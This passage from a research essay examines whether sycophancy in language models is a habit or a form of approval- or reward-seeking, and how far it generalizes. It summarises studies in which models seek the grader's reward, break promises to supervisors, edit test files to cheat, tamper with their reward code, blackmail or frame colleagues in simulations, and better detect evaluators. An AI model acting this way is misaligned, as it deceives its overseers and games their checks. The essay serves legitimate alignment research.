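A steering experiment covers only the first two rows, where both models behave the same way. More prompts, a stronger vector or a random control vector would make the experiment more reliable but would not distinguish the models, because the vector acts on a score that both processes feed into.

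Real models are harder to classify because a habit can have exceptions, such as "agree unless the user seems to enjoy an argument". A habit with enough exceptions will look like approval-seeking in every familiar situation, so the new belief has to be one that no exception from training covers. The large effects of ordinary prompts therefore don't show whether a model is seeking approval. Buchan's model, for instance, was sycophantic as a casual friend but hardly at all as an expert. An approval-seeker might behave like that, but so might a model that has only learnt how friends and experts talk.

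The test can also fail in the other direction. A model that seeks approval might have the new information but not use it, for instance because nothing in the conversation prompts the model to recall it. Continued agreement is therefore not enough to show that a model agrees out of habit.

### A maze-solver with a movable target

A system can be easy to steer and still have something like a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one such system, a network that earlier researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

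Whichever target it went for, the mouse passed a rough version of the counterfactual test, because it took a different route when the walls were different, even in mazes that were new to it. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the network that track where the cheese is, each a grid of activations that roughly matches the maze's layout. By editing these activations, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose. Their control was only partial, and they concluded that the network represents its target redundantly.

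Turner and several of the same researchers also tried a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with the cheese in the maze and without it. When they subtracted this vector, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. A better explanation than cheese-seeking being a mere habit is that the subtraction removed the network's information about the cheese, and the network used the same machinery to reach a different target. Ease of suppression therefore doesn't show that a behaviour is a mere habit.

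A sycophancy vector could work like this, by changing what the model predicts the user will like, or it could work by blocking a habit. The maze experiment can't show which, and it used a small network with a visible target. But it does refute the general claim that steerable behaviour is never goal-directed.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment in the third row of the table, but on a different behaviour, reward-seeking. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever process scores or monitors its outputs) and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns high reward through habits alone, without representing the grader, doesn't count. The definition covers both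 a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt is an unreliable way to change what a model believes. The model may not believe the statement, or it may recognize that it is being tested. In one reply that Højmark and colleagues quote, the model decides to side with users over graders because it expects graders to reward that choice.

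They therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, written as though some fact were true. They wrote about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each set of invented preferences. In one document, programs using list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. The documents describe what graders or people prefer but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, because the model being trained might then simply copy that behaviour.

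Early attempts failed because the models drew further conclusions. A model that learns that the grader likes list comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues dealt with this by setting two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

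gap = R(grader wants them, users do not) − R(users want them, grader does not)

The gap is near zero if the model ignores both the grader and users, positive if it follows the grader, and negative if it follows users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model's lean towards the grader, and note that training still moved the gaps towards users.

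### What happened during o3's training

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three matters of coding style and every pairing of four authorities (the fourth was a set of fictional EU regulations). On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other authorities as training went on, while their preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks, but the evidence was mixed on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

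Using list comprehensions is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the job. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards completing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

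| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at close to the 87% rate, so the documents did not teach it to do so. The belief that the grader rewards honesty is what changed its behaviour. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports.

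In one example, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, considers how the grader will score the task, makes the promise and then uses the tool anyway. The researchers picked this example for its clarity. The difference between 87% and 9% is much better evidence than the transcript, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it, or mention it and then do something else.

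Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the increase during training, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found none adequate. Fine-tuning on documents might also change more than the intended belief. This would be a serious concern for a single measurement, but it doesn't easily explain why the same documents had a much larger effect on the late checkpoint.

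Further support comes from models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, rewarded for passing coding tests until they learnt to cheat by editing the test files. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another open model, Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned this way of cheating, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learnt something broader than how to edit test files.

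The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable problems. This is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues needed many revisions of their documents and training recipe to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor set-up. Another possibility is that Olmo's training, unlike o3's, does not produce reward-seeking.

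### Which strategies training favours

Whether to expect reward-seeking elsewhere may depend partly on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a toy model, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. Arguments like this have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, which should make such arguments easier to test.

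Varied training environments might favour a general strategy, working out what the grader wants and doing it, over simple habits. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training lasts 10,000 rounds. The general strategy earns full reward in every environment, but each environment also has its own simple habit that earns full reward. With one environment, training can reinforce the habit 10,000 times, and the habit probably had a head start because it is simpler. With 1,000 environments, training can reinforce each habit in only 10 rounds, but it can reinforce the general strategy in all 10,000.

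Agreeing with the user is a local habit, since it is rewarded in conversation but doesn't help on a coding test. If the argument is right, training mostly on conversations should tend to produce models that flatter out of habit. Training on code, maths and many other tasks as well gives a model more incentive to learn to work out what each grader rewards. It might then flatter people only where it predicts that flattery will score well, so its sycophancy could fall on most tests without the model becoming any more honest.

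Such a model might seek something other than the grader's reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that training could favour. It does not single out reward-seeking as the one that will emerge, and it stresses that none of them is certain to arise.

### A test for sycophancy

These experiments concern graders, coding style and dishonesty during a task, not flattery. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a model opposite beliefs about what brings approval and then measures how sycophantic it is towards ordinary users.

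The closest case is the version of gpt-oss-120b that Højmark and colleagues trained to please users, but they gave it that aim deliberately and scored it on its coding style. They also cite Marks and colleagues (2025), who taught a model what reward models prefer and found that it began to behave accordingly. That is a kind of sycophancy towards the reward model rather than a person.

The method would transfer fairly directly. Researchers could take an assistant that agrees too readily with people's opinions and train one copy on documents saying that users like agreement while the grader rewards contradiction. Another copy would get the reverse. The possible causes of the agreement lead to different predictions:

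| Cause of the agreement | Users like agreement, grader rewards contradiction | Users like contradiction, grader rewards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Agrees | Agrees |
| Seeking the user's approval | Agrees | Contradicts |
| Seeking the grader's reward | Contradicts | Agrees |

Each column on its own leaves two of the causes tied, so the experiment needs both.

The coding experiments could largely avoid a further complication. A model that contradicts users after learning that they like contradiction may just be trying to give them what they want, which is not much of a fault. To separate helpfulness from approval-seeking, the documents could describe users who sincerely ask for candour but give higher ratings to flattery. A model trying to help should then be candid, while one seeking high ratings should flatter.

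Steering could be useful here if the vector changed only the model's belief, and any change in behaviour followed from that. Højmark and colleagues mention an experiment of this kind in Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic steered against the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The equivalent for sycophancy would be a vector for "this reply will please the user". If subtracting it reduced sycophancy, that would be evidence of approval-seeking, provided the vector represented a prediction of approval and not agreement itself. Buchan had difficulty separating sycophantic agreement from agreement in general, which suggests that this would be hard to establish.

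### Habit or approval-seeking?

The case for habit is that it requires so little of the model. Training can make flattery more common even when the model has no idea what anyone approves of, and even when the reward has nothing to do with flattery. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this second possibility trait hitchhiking. They describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

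change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z records whether a reply has the trait, and w is how strongly training favours that reply. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to maths problems, and half of them begin by praising the question. Thirty of those 50 are correct, as are 20 of the other 50. The grader rewards only correct answers. The covariance of z and w is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and dividing by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.1. The share of answers with praise therefore rises from 50% to 60%, although the grader didn't reward praise. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models with a common reinforcement learning method, their estimates closely tracked how the traits changed. This shows that a trait's spread under reinforcement learning is not evidence of a goal, but it doesn't show that sycophancy spread in this way.

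The internal evidence is also compatible with habit. Chen, Ying and colleagues found attention heads that carry the user's opinion to the point where the model answers, and a model following a rule as crude as "give weight to what the user said" would use them. Researchers have not needed to assume that these heads carry a prediction of how the user will react, but they have not looked very hard for one.

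One reason to think a model might seek approval is that preference training rewards replies that annotators like. Always agreeing is a fairly good way to get that reward, but predicting each annotator's taste is better, because some people dislike flattery and most would prefer to hear that their code has a bug. A capable enough model might therefore shift from agreeing by habit to predicting what each annotator will like as training continues. The o3 checkpoints show a similar change, with the late one depending on its beliefs about the grader far more than the early one did.

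Højmark and colleagues make two suggestions, neither of which they tested, that support opposite views on whether sycophancy is goal-directed. The first is that a model might rely on "user-satisfaction heuristics" in ordinary chat and reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning environments. Everyday sycophancy would then be a habit, even in a model that seeks reward elsewhere. The second is that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, which would make sycophancy a likely place to find reward-seeking.

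Habit seems the better guess for the models in most of the steering experiments, such as Llama 2 and Gemma 2. These models are small, they probably had much less reinforcement learning on varied tasks than o3, and nothing in their behaviour so far requires the more elaborate explanation. The guess is much less safe for current frontier models, and experiments on Llama 2 add little support for it there.

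The practical difference would appear when developers test or train a model that knows a lot about how they grade it. In a shorter account of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only update such a model's beliefs about what earns reward. Training on examples of candour may make a habitual flatterer more candid, but a reward-seeker may learn only that this grader marks flattery down. It would then do well on a sycophancy test because it was still seeking reward.

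## Superficial as narrow in how it generalizes

A model that flatters out of habit might do it only when someone mentions politics, or it might do it in every conversation. When people call sycophancy narrow or broad, they could be talking about any of three ranges:

- the situations in which the model is sycophantic, such as questions about politics, maths problems or requests for feedback on a poem
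- the other behaviours that become more common when someone trains a model to be sycophantic, such as lying or helping with dangerous requests
- the prompts on which a particular steering vector changes how sycophantic the model is.

The first two describe the behaviour, but the third depends just as much on how researchers made the vector. A vector made from multiple-choice questions about politics may not reduce sycophancy in feedback on poems because it mostly captured the answer format, even if the same disposition causes both kinds of sycophancy. Another vector may reduce sycophancy on every prompt because it makes the model less willing to say yes to anything, which tells us little about how far the model's sycophancy extends.

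### Where sycophancy appears

Different tests put different kinds of pressure on a model. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) lists several, including increasingly forceful rebuttals, a user whose self-image needs protecting, and a false premise hidden in a proof. In one experiment it cites, asking only "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. In another, whether the user's input was a question or an assertion made a large difference. Buchan's casual and expert prompts had a similarly large effect.

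If a single disposition caused all this, the models that are most sycophantic on one test should tend to be the most sycophantic on others. *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between the tests in Syco-bench, which include taking the user's side, mirroring their views and accepting their delusions. This might mean that sycophancy is several separate habits, but noisy tests also correlate weakly, even when they measure the same thing. Developers may also have trained against some forms of sycophancy and not others.

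Training experiments avoid the last problem, because the researchers decide what the model learns. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on about 10,000 sycophantic replies, most of them about politics or science. They then removed every subject in the training data from their sycophancy test, which left 71 questions, 52 of them about maths. They measured the change as a share of the room for increase:

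Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if sycophancy rises from 20% to 60%, Δ is 0.5. In six of the models Δ was between 0.22 and 0.83, and in the other two it was close to zero. So a model that learns to flatter people mainly about politics and science may also give in to them about arithmetic. The estimates are rough because few questions were left, but they suggest that newly learnt sycophancy is not specific to one subject.

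### Three directions in one model

Sycophancy could still be narrow in another way, if agreeing with people and praising them were separate habits. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, by Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to find out from a model's activations. They classified replies by whether the user's claim was true and whether the model agreed with it. For the sum 18 − 12, the possibilities are:

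| | User claims 6 (true) | User claims 5 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

The questions came from nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of simple statements such as which country a city is in. Vennemeyer and colleagues used only questions the model answered reliably when the user offered no opinion, so they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy. They also added praise such as "You are brilliant" to some replies, whether or not the model agreed with the user. To make sure the praise was excessive, they had the user claim to be a professor of mathematics at Caltech.

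The direction for each behaviour was the average activation at the end of replies that showed it, minus the average for all other replies. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both in all layers, with similarities below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

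They then steered three models with these directions. The table shows the average change over all layers, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the change in the behaviour they targeted, and the second is the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Vector | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
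| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the three behaviours have separate representations and that developers can steer each of them independently.

### Several habits or one disposition?

The small side effects are less informative than they look. Because the model already knew the answers, it agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones before steering. The researchers therefore added the vector for sycophantic agreement and subtracted the one for genuine agreement. A single vector for agreement in general would have given much the same results, because adding it could not raise the model's agreement with true claims, which was already complete, and subtracting it could hardly lower its agreement with false ones, which was already close to zero.

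A harder test used common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Without steering, Qwen3-30B endorsed a user's false claim in 49.8% of its replies and a true one in 6.2%, so both rates could rise or fall. Subtracting the sycophantic vector reduced sycophantic agreement by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Adding the genuine vector increased genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. It would be hard to get both results from one general agreement vector, so the two directions seem to have different effects, though small ones.

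Even so, the model may not have a separate habit for each. Suppose it keeps track of only two things, whether it is agreeing with the user and whether what it is saying is true. Agreement moves the first number of a two-number activation to +1 or −1, and truth moves the second to +s or −s. Genuine agreement is then at (1, s) and sycophantic agreement at (1, −s). If all four kinds of reply in the grid are equally common, subtracting averages as Vennemeyer and colleagues did gives directions proportional to these two vectors, and their cosine similarity is

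(1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

The similarity is 0.99 when s is 0.07, and 0.07 when s is 0.93. It would therefore fall just as they observed if the model's signal for truth started out faint and became almost as strong as its signal for agreement. No part of the model would need to represent sycophancy as such. Adding (1, −s) would push the model both to agree and to say something false. The two pushes would reinforce each other when the user is wrong and largely cancel when the user is right, so the steering would be selective too.

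This toy model may be wrong, but it shows that the geometry is compatible with a single tendency to agree combined with some knowledge of what is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

Praise and agreement do seem to be separate outputs, but they could still have a common cause. A waiter who wants a bigger tip may smile more and also compliment the customer's choice of wine. The manager could stop either one without affecting the other, and the waiter would still want the tip. Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote the praise themselves and measured the effect of steering by having the model complete the phrase "you are", so their experiment doesn't show whether something in the model leads it both to praise people and to agree with them in ordinary conversations.

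Jain and colleagues faced the same question with their warm, ingratiating and conflict-avoiding characters. From layer 14 onwards, a probe identified which character the model was playing from its activations without error, while a classifier given only the replies was right 57.8% of the time. The probe's accuracy is weak evidence for separate kinds of sycophancy, because each character had its own system prompt and the probe may have detected the prompt. Without those prompts, when only the situation put pressure on the model, a probe was still 96.7% accurate, though Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this might reflect the wording of the situations.

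They also found that the three characters share one dominant direction and differ only along weaker ones. We would expect this if the model had one disposition that it expressed in three styles, but also if all three prompts told the model to be agreeable in some way.

### What training on sycophancy brings along

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether sycophancy could lead to worse behaviour. They trained models on a curriculum of increasingly serious ways to game a reward, from political sycophancy to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the models a chance to edit the code that calculated their own reward, which the models had not been trained to do. Some did, but rarely. Because the curriculum had several steps, the tampering can't be attributed to sycophancy alone.

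Researchers have since found that much narrower training can have broader effects. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Domingues and colleagues describe the original experiment, in which GPT-4o learnt to write insecure code and then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

Domingues and colleagues tested whether sycophancy can spread like this. After training their eight models on sycophantic replies, they measured five other behaviours: deception, discrimination, abusive content, help with dangerous requests, and hostility to human oversight. The average Δ was 0.33, more than twice the figure for training on bad financial advice. The models did not get worse at maths or at following instructions, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

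Some of this spread may just be sycophancy showing up in tests of other behaviours. All 402 questions about hostility to human oversight present a statement for the model to agree or disagree with, and so do 158 of the 400 about abusive content. A model that has learnt to agree with everything would do badly on these without having become hostile or abusive. The deception questions pressure the model to deny information it has, which is also close to sycophancy.

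But this can't explain everything. Judges rated 17% of the sycophantic models' answers as misaligned on eight neutral, open-ended questions that don't ask for agreement. The researchers did not ask the original models these questions, but those models scored 0% after training on insecure code, so their original rate is probably close to zero.

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to agree with users' opinions on survey questions and found that the effect barely spread to other behaviours. Misalignment rose by less than 5 percentage points on tests of truthfulness, willingness to help with harmful requests, willingness to lie, and answers to open-ended questions.

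The disagreement is most likely due to the training data. Domingues and colleagues chose the most blatant version of each dataset, whereas siding with a user on a survey question is fairly mild. If this is right, blatant sycophancy generalizes and mild sycophancy mostly doesn't, but nobody has tested this by varying only the severity.

Baek and colleagues did find a different side effect. Their sycophantic models were better at identifying whether an AI researcher or an ordinary user had written a prompt from its style alone. The improvement was statistically significant in three of the four models. A model that is more sensitive to who is asking could become harder to evaluate without becoming more harmful, and the usual tests of misalignment would not detect this.

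### Spread depends on the lesson

More is known about reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that learn to hack in one domain also hack in domains they haven't seen. The evidence on whether they start to behave badly in other ways is less consistent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o that had learnt to hack coding tasks scored 0% on the main test of misalignment but showed some misaligned behaviour on other tests.

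Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a wider effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for instance by stopping the program before the tests ran. As it learnt to cheat, it also became more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in simulated office scenarios. When the training prompt said cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still learnt to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learnt to cheat.

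The cheating was the same in both cases, so the spread must have depended on something else the model learnt. Plausibly, cheating strengthens a general tendency to misbehave only when it goes against the developers' wishes. The result may not hold for every model, since Jose and Stastny mention a replication on other models in which such prompts had no measurable benefit.

They also tried to produce the same effect before the model learnt to reward hack, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learnt to reward hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. What a model says about a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to which other behaviours will accompany it.

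If sycophancy works similarly, how far it spreads will depend partly on what it seems to be an example of. Flattery that the training data presents as kindness to a nervous beginner might spread less than flattery that is plainly a lie. This second range therefore reflects both the behaviour and what the model learns from it.

Small features of the data can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in reply length explained much of why a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Estimates of spread from a single dataset, including the 0.33 for sycophancy, therefore deserve some caution.

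Training on other kinds of data can also make a model more sycophantic. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, training on bad advice and other harmful data increased sycophancy by an average of 0.13 and deception by far more (0.43). Training on good replies to the same prompts left sycophancy unchanged. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference data that is not about sycophancy can also increase agreement with users, although the data was not thoroughly filtered for references to sycophancy.

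*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) suggests that sycophancy is more coherent and that reward hacking is brittle and narrow, because the same training methods amplified sycophancy but suppressed hacking. As further evidence, it reports that a small and a large model differed roughly ten times as much in labelling examples of reward hacking as in labelling examples of sycophancy. But the models' agreement on sycophancy shows that the behaviour is regular, not that it is broad, since two models can share a narrow habit.

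### A strong direction can be broad or narrow

A behaviour with one strong direction can still generalize broadly. Emergent misalignment is a good example. Domingues and colleagues cite work that explains it by a few steerable directions, and other work that produced it by adding about the smallest possible adapter to a model. Yet its effects range from medical advice to opinions about human extinction.

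A narrow habit, on the other hand, may have no direction that anyone can use. Suppose a model defers to doctors about medicine and to lawyers about law, but not to doctors about law or lawyers about medicine. The first number of its activation is +1 for a doctor and −1 for a lawyer, and the second is +1 for medicine and −1 for law:

| | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Model defers | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
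| Model does not defer | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The two averages are the same, so subtracting one from the other gives a vector of zeros, and steering with it has no effect. A researcher might conclude that the model has no such habit, even though it follows the rule perfectly. A later layer might work out whether the profession matches the subject. That layer would then have a usable direction, but the researcher would have to look there to find it.

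How well a vector carries over to new prompts is not a good guide either. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared vectors computed from arithmetic and from factual claims in Llama-3.3-70B and found a cosine similarity of 0.68, which suggests the two subjects have a good deal in common. They also tested steering on long conversations in which users kept pressing a false belief, but they computed new vectors from replies in that same benchmark. The experiment shows that a vector exists for such conversations, but it doesn't test whether one computed from arithmetic would work there.

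### Measuring breadth directly

The most direct experiment would train a model to change one form of sycophancy and measure the effect on the others. Researchers could train several copies of a model, each to be more sycophantic in one way, such as deferring to opinions, capitulating, praising people or softening criticism. For each copy, they would train a control on the same prompts with candid replies. They would then test every copy and control on all four forms. They would also test unrelated behaviours such as lying, using questions that a model can't fail merely by agreeing.

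If training on praise increases praise by 40 percentage points and capitulation by 30, the two probably share a disposition. If capitulation rises by only 2 points, they are probably separate habits, at least in that model. Domingues and colleagues' method already has most of what this test would need, including the controls, but their training data doesn't separate different kinds of sycophancy.

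Researchers should also train each form of sycophancy out of the model and measure the others, to test how broad the model's existing sycophancy is. Making a model more sycophantic shows how newly learnt sycophancy spreads, but the sycophancy it already had may be narrower or broader.

Two partial results of this kind already exist, and they differ. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained a model to stop capitulating, but it still matched users' stated opinions almost as often as before. Mohsin and colleagues rewarded several kinds of candour at once, which also reduced sycophancy under a form of pressure left out of the training. The models or the forms of sycophancy may explain the difference, but training on several forms at once could also generalize more broadly than training on one.

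## Superficial as absent from the pretrained model

Training a model on one kind of flattery can make other kinds more common, but the model may already have had some of those other kinds before anyone trained it to be an assistant. Whether that would make sycophancy more or less superficial depends on which debate's meaning of "superficial" one uses.

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis call training superficial when the pretrained model already had the ability. People who call sycophancy a shallow artifact usually mean that the pretrained model did *not* have it, and that post-training put it there. The same finding therefore counts in opposite directions:

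| Finding | Is the training superficial? | Is the sycophancy superficial? |
|---|---|---|
| The base model is already sycophantic | Yes, because post-training added little | No, because the behaviour goes back to pretraining |
| The base model is not sycophantic | No, because post-training added something | Yes, because post-training put it there |

The two groups may agree on all the facts, since one uses "superficial" to describe the change that training made and the other uses it to describe the behaviour. When people call sycophancy superficial, they usually mean the behaviour, so the relevant question is whether the base model lacks it.

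It is hard to tell whether a behaviour is absent from the pretrained model, because a base model will continue almost any text. It will produce flattery if given the first half of a scene between a king and his courtier, but that is weak evidence that it is sycophantic. A better test is how often it agrees with people when the text doesn't call for flattery, compared with the assistant built on it. Even then, a base model has no settled character of its own. Researchers give it the start of a conversation and measure the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations, which may depend on small details of formatting.

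### An early disagreement

Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic published the first well-known measurements of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their questions, an invented user gives a short biography that reveals a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the model to choose between two answers. Larger models sided with the user much more often. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with none agreed about as often as the rest. Perez and colleagues suggested that the agreement might come from internet text, in which like-minded people often talk to each other.

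Wei and colleagues describe the result in two ways in the same paper. They first say that RLHF increases sycophancy, and later that it does not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increases it.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found the result startling, because nothing in the prompt gives a base model reason to expect this particular assistant to be sycophantic. In 2023 nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's base models on the questions about language research and found almost no sycophancy at any size. The original davinci model sided with the user 53.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. Only some of the later models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions clearly agreed with users.

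Readers looked for a difference in method that would explain the conflict, but it remained unexplained. One pointed out that Anthropic's prompts ended with a few extra words that introduced the answer. Adding them raised davinci's figure to 56.7% and slightly lowered that of a newer base model. Counting how often the user's answer was more likely, instead of averaging its probability, changed little. Another reader suspected that Anthropic had started from a model already trained to imitate a helpful assistant rather than a true base model, though Perez had denied this.

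Wei and colleagues' measurements of Google's PaLM base models supported Anthropic's finding. Averaged over the three topics, agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by another 10.0% from there to the 540-billion-parameter model. Without the biographies, the models had no particular preference for the answers the users would have liked, so they were responding to the users' views.

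Wei and colleagues could not explain why size matters, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the biography. If that is right, a small base model may get a low sycophancy score only because it can't infer the user's view from the biography, and it might agree if the user stated the answer outright.

Instruction tuning increased agreement further, by an average of 26.0% in the smallest model. The tuning was supervised training on ordinary language tasks, without preference ratings, so annotators' preference for agreement can't explain the increase. Wei and colleagues suspect that the training data never taught the models to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions. They also mention that ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests, which suggests that post-training can also reduce agreement.

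### Separating the push from the lead

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. Whether a model changes its answer depends on how strongly a suggestion moves it and how firmly it held the answer beforehand, and post-training affects both.

They measured the two separately on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities for the lettered options show how far its own answer is ahead of the one that someone suggests:

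gap = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

They computed the gap for the question alone and again with the suggestion added. The push is the amount of the lead that the suggestion took away:

push = gap without suggestion − gap with suggestion

A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's first choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. Here is an invented example:

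| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of own answer | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Probability of suggested answer | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Gap without suggestion | ln(0.70/0.10) = 1.95 | ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55 |
| Push | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gap with suggestion | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| Result | Flips | Keeps its answer |

The suggestion moved the post-trained model twice as far as the base model. The post-trained model's odds in favour of its own answer fell from 95:1 to less than 2:1, but because it still favoured that answer, a count of changed answers would include only the base model.

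The push can also mislead, because its size depends partly on how decisive the model is. Suppose post-training only made the model more decisive, multiplying every difference in log-probability by the same number. Every gap and every push would grow by that factor, and the same answers would flip. A larger push in a more decisive model may therefore be partly a change of scale. In the example, the push went from slightly more than the whole lead to 88% of it, so the post-trained model deferred less relative to its lead. It seems best to report both the push and the flip, as Yao and colleagues do, and to compare models on questions where their leads are similar.

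The researchers tested 13 checkpoints, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four were the base models OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and the rest were the released assistants built on them and several intermediate stages. Llama 3.1 has two sets of descendants, Meta's own assistant and Tülu 3, which other researchers trained openly from the same base. The tests used four sets of questions, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, and 40 ways of suggesting an answer, which varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was supposed to be and how strongly they put it. To measure sycophancy, the researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and suggested a wrong answer.

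Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second by between about 2 and 20, without a corresponding gain in accuracy. On MMLU, for instance, Mistral got 58% right both before and after. A suggestion typically moved a given model by a broadly similar amount whether the lead was small or large, so whether the answer flipped depended mostly on the lead. This explains how a released model can change its answers less often than its base even when suggestions move it no less.

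### Deference is already there

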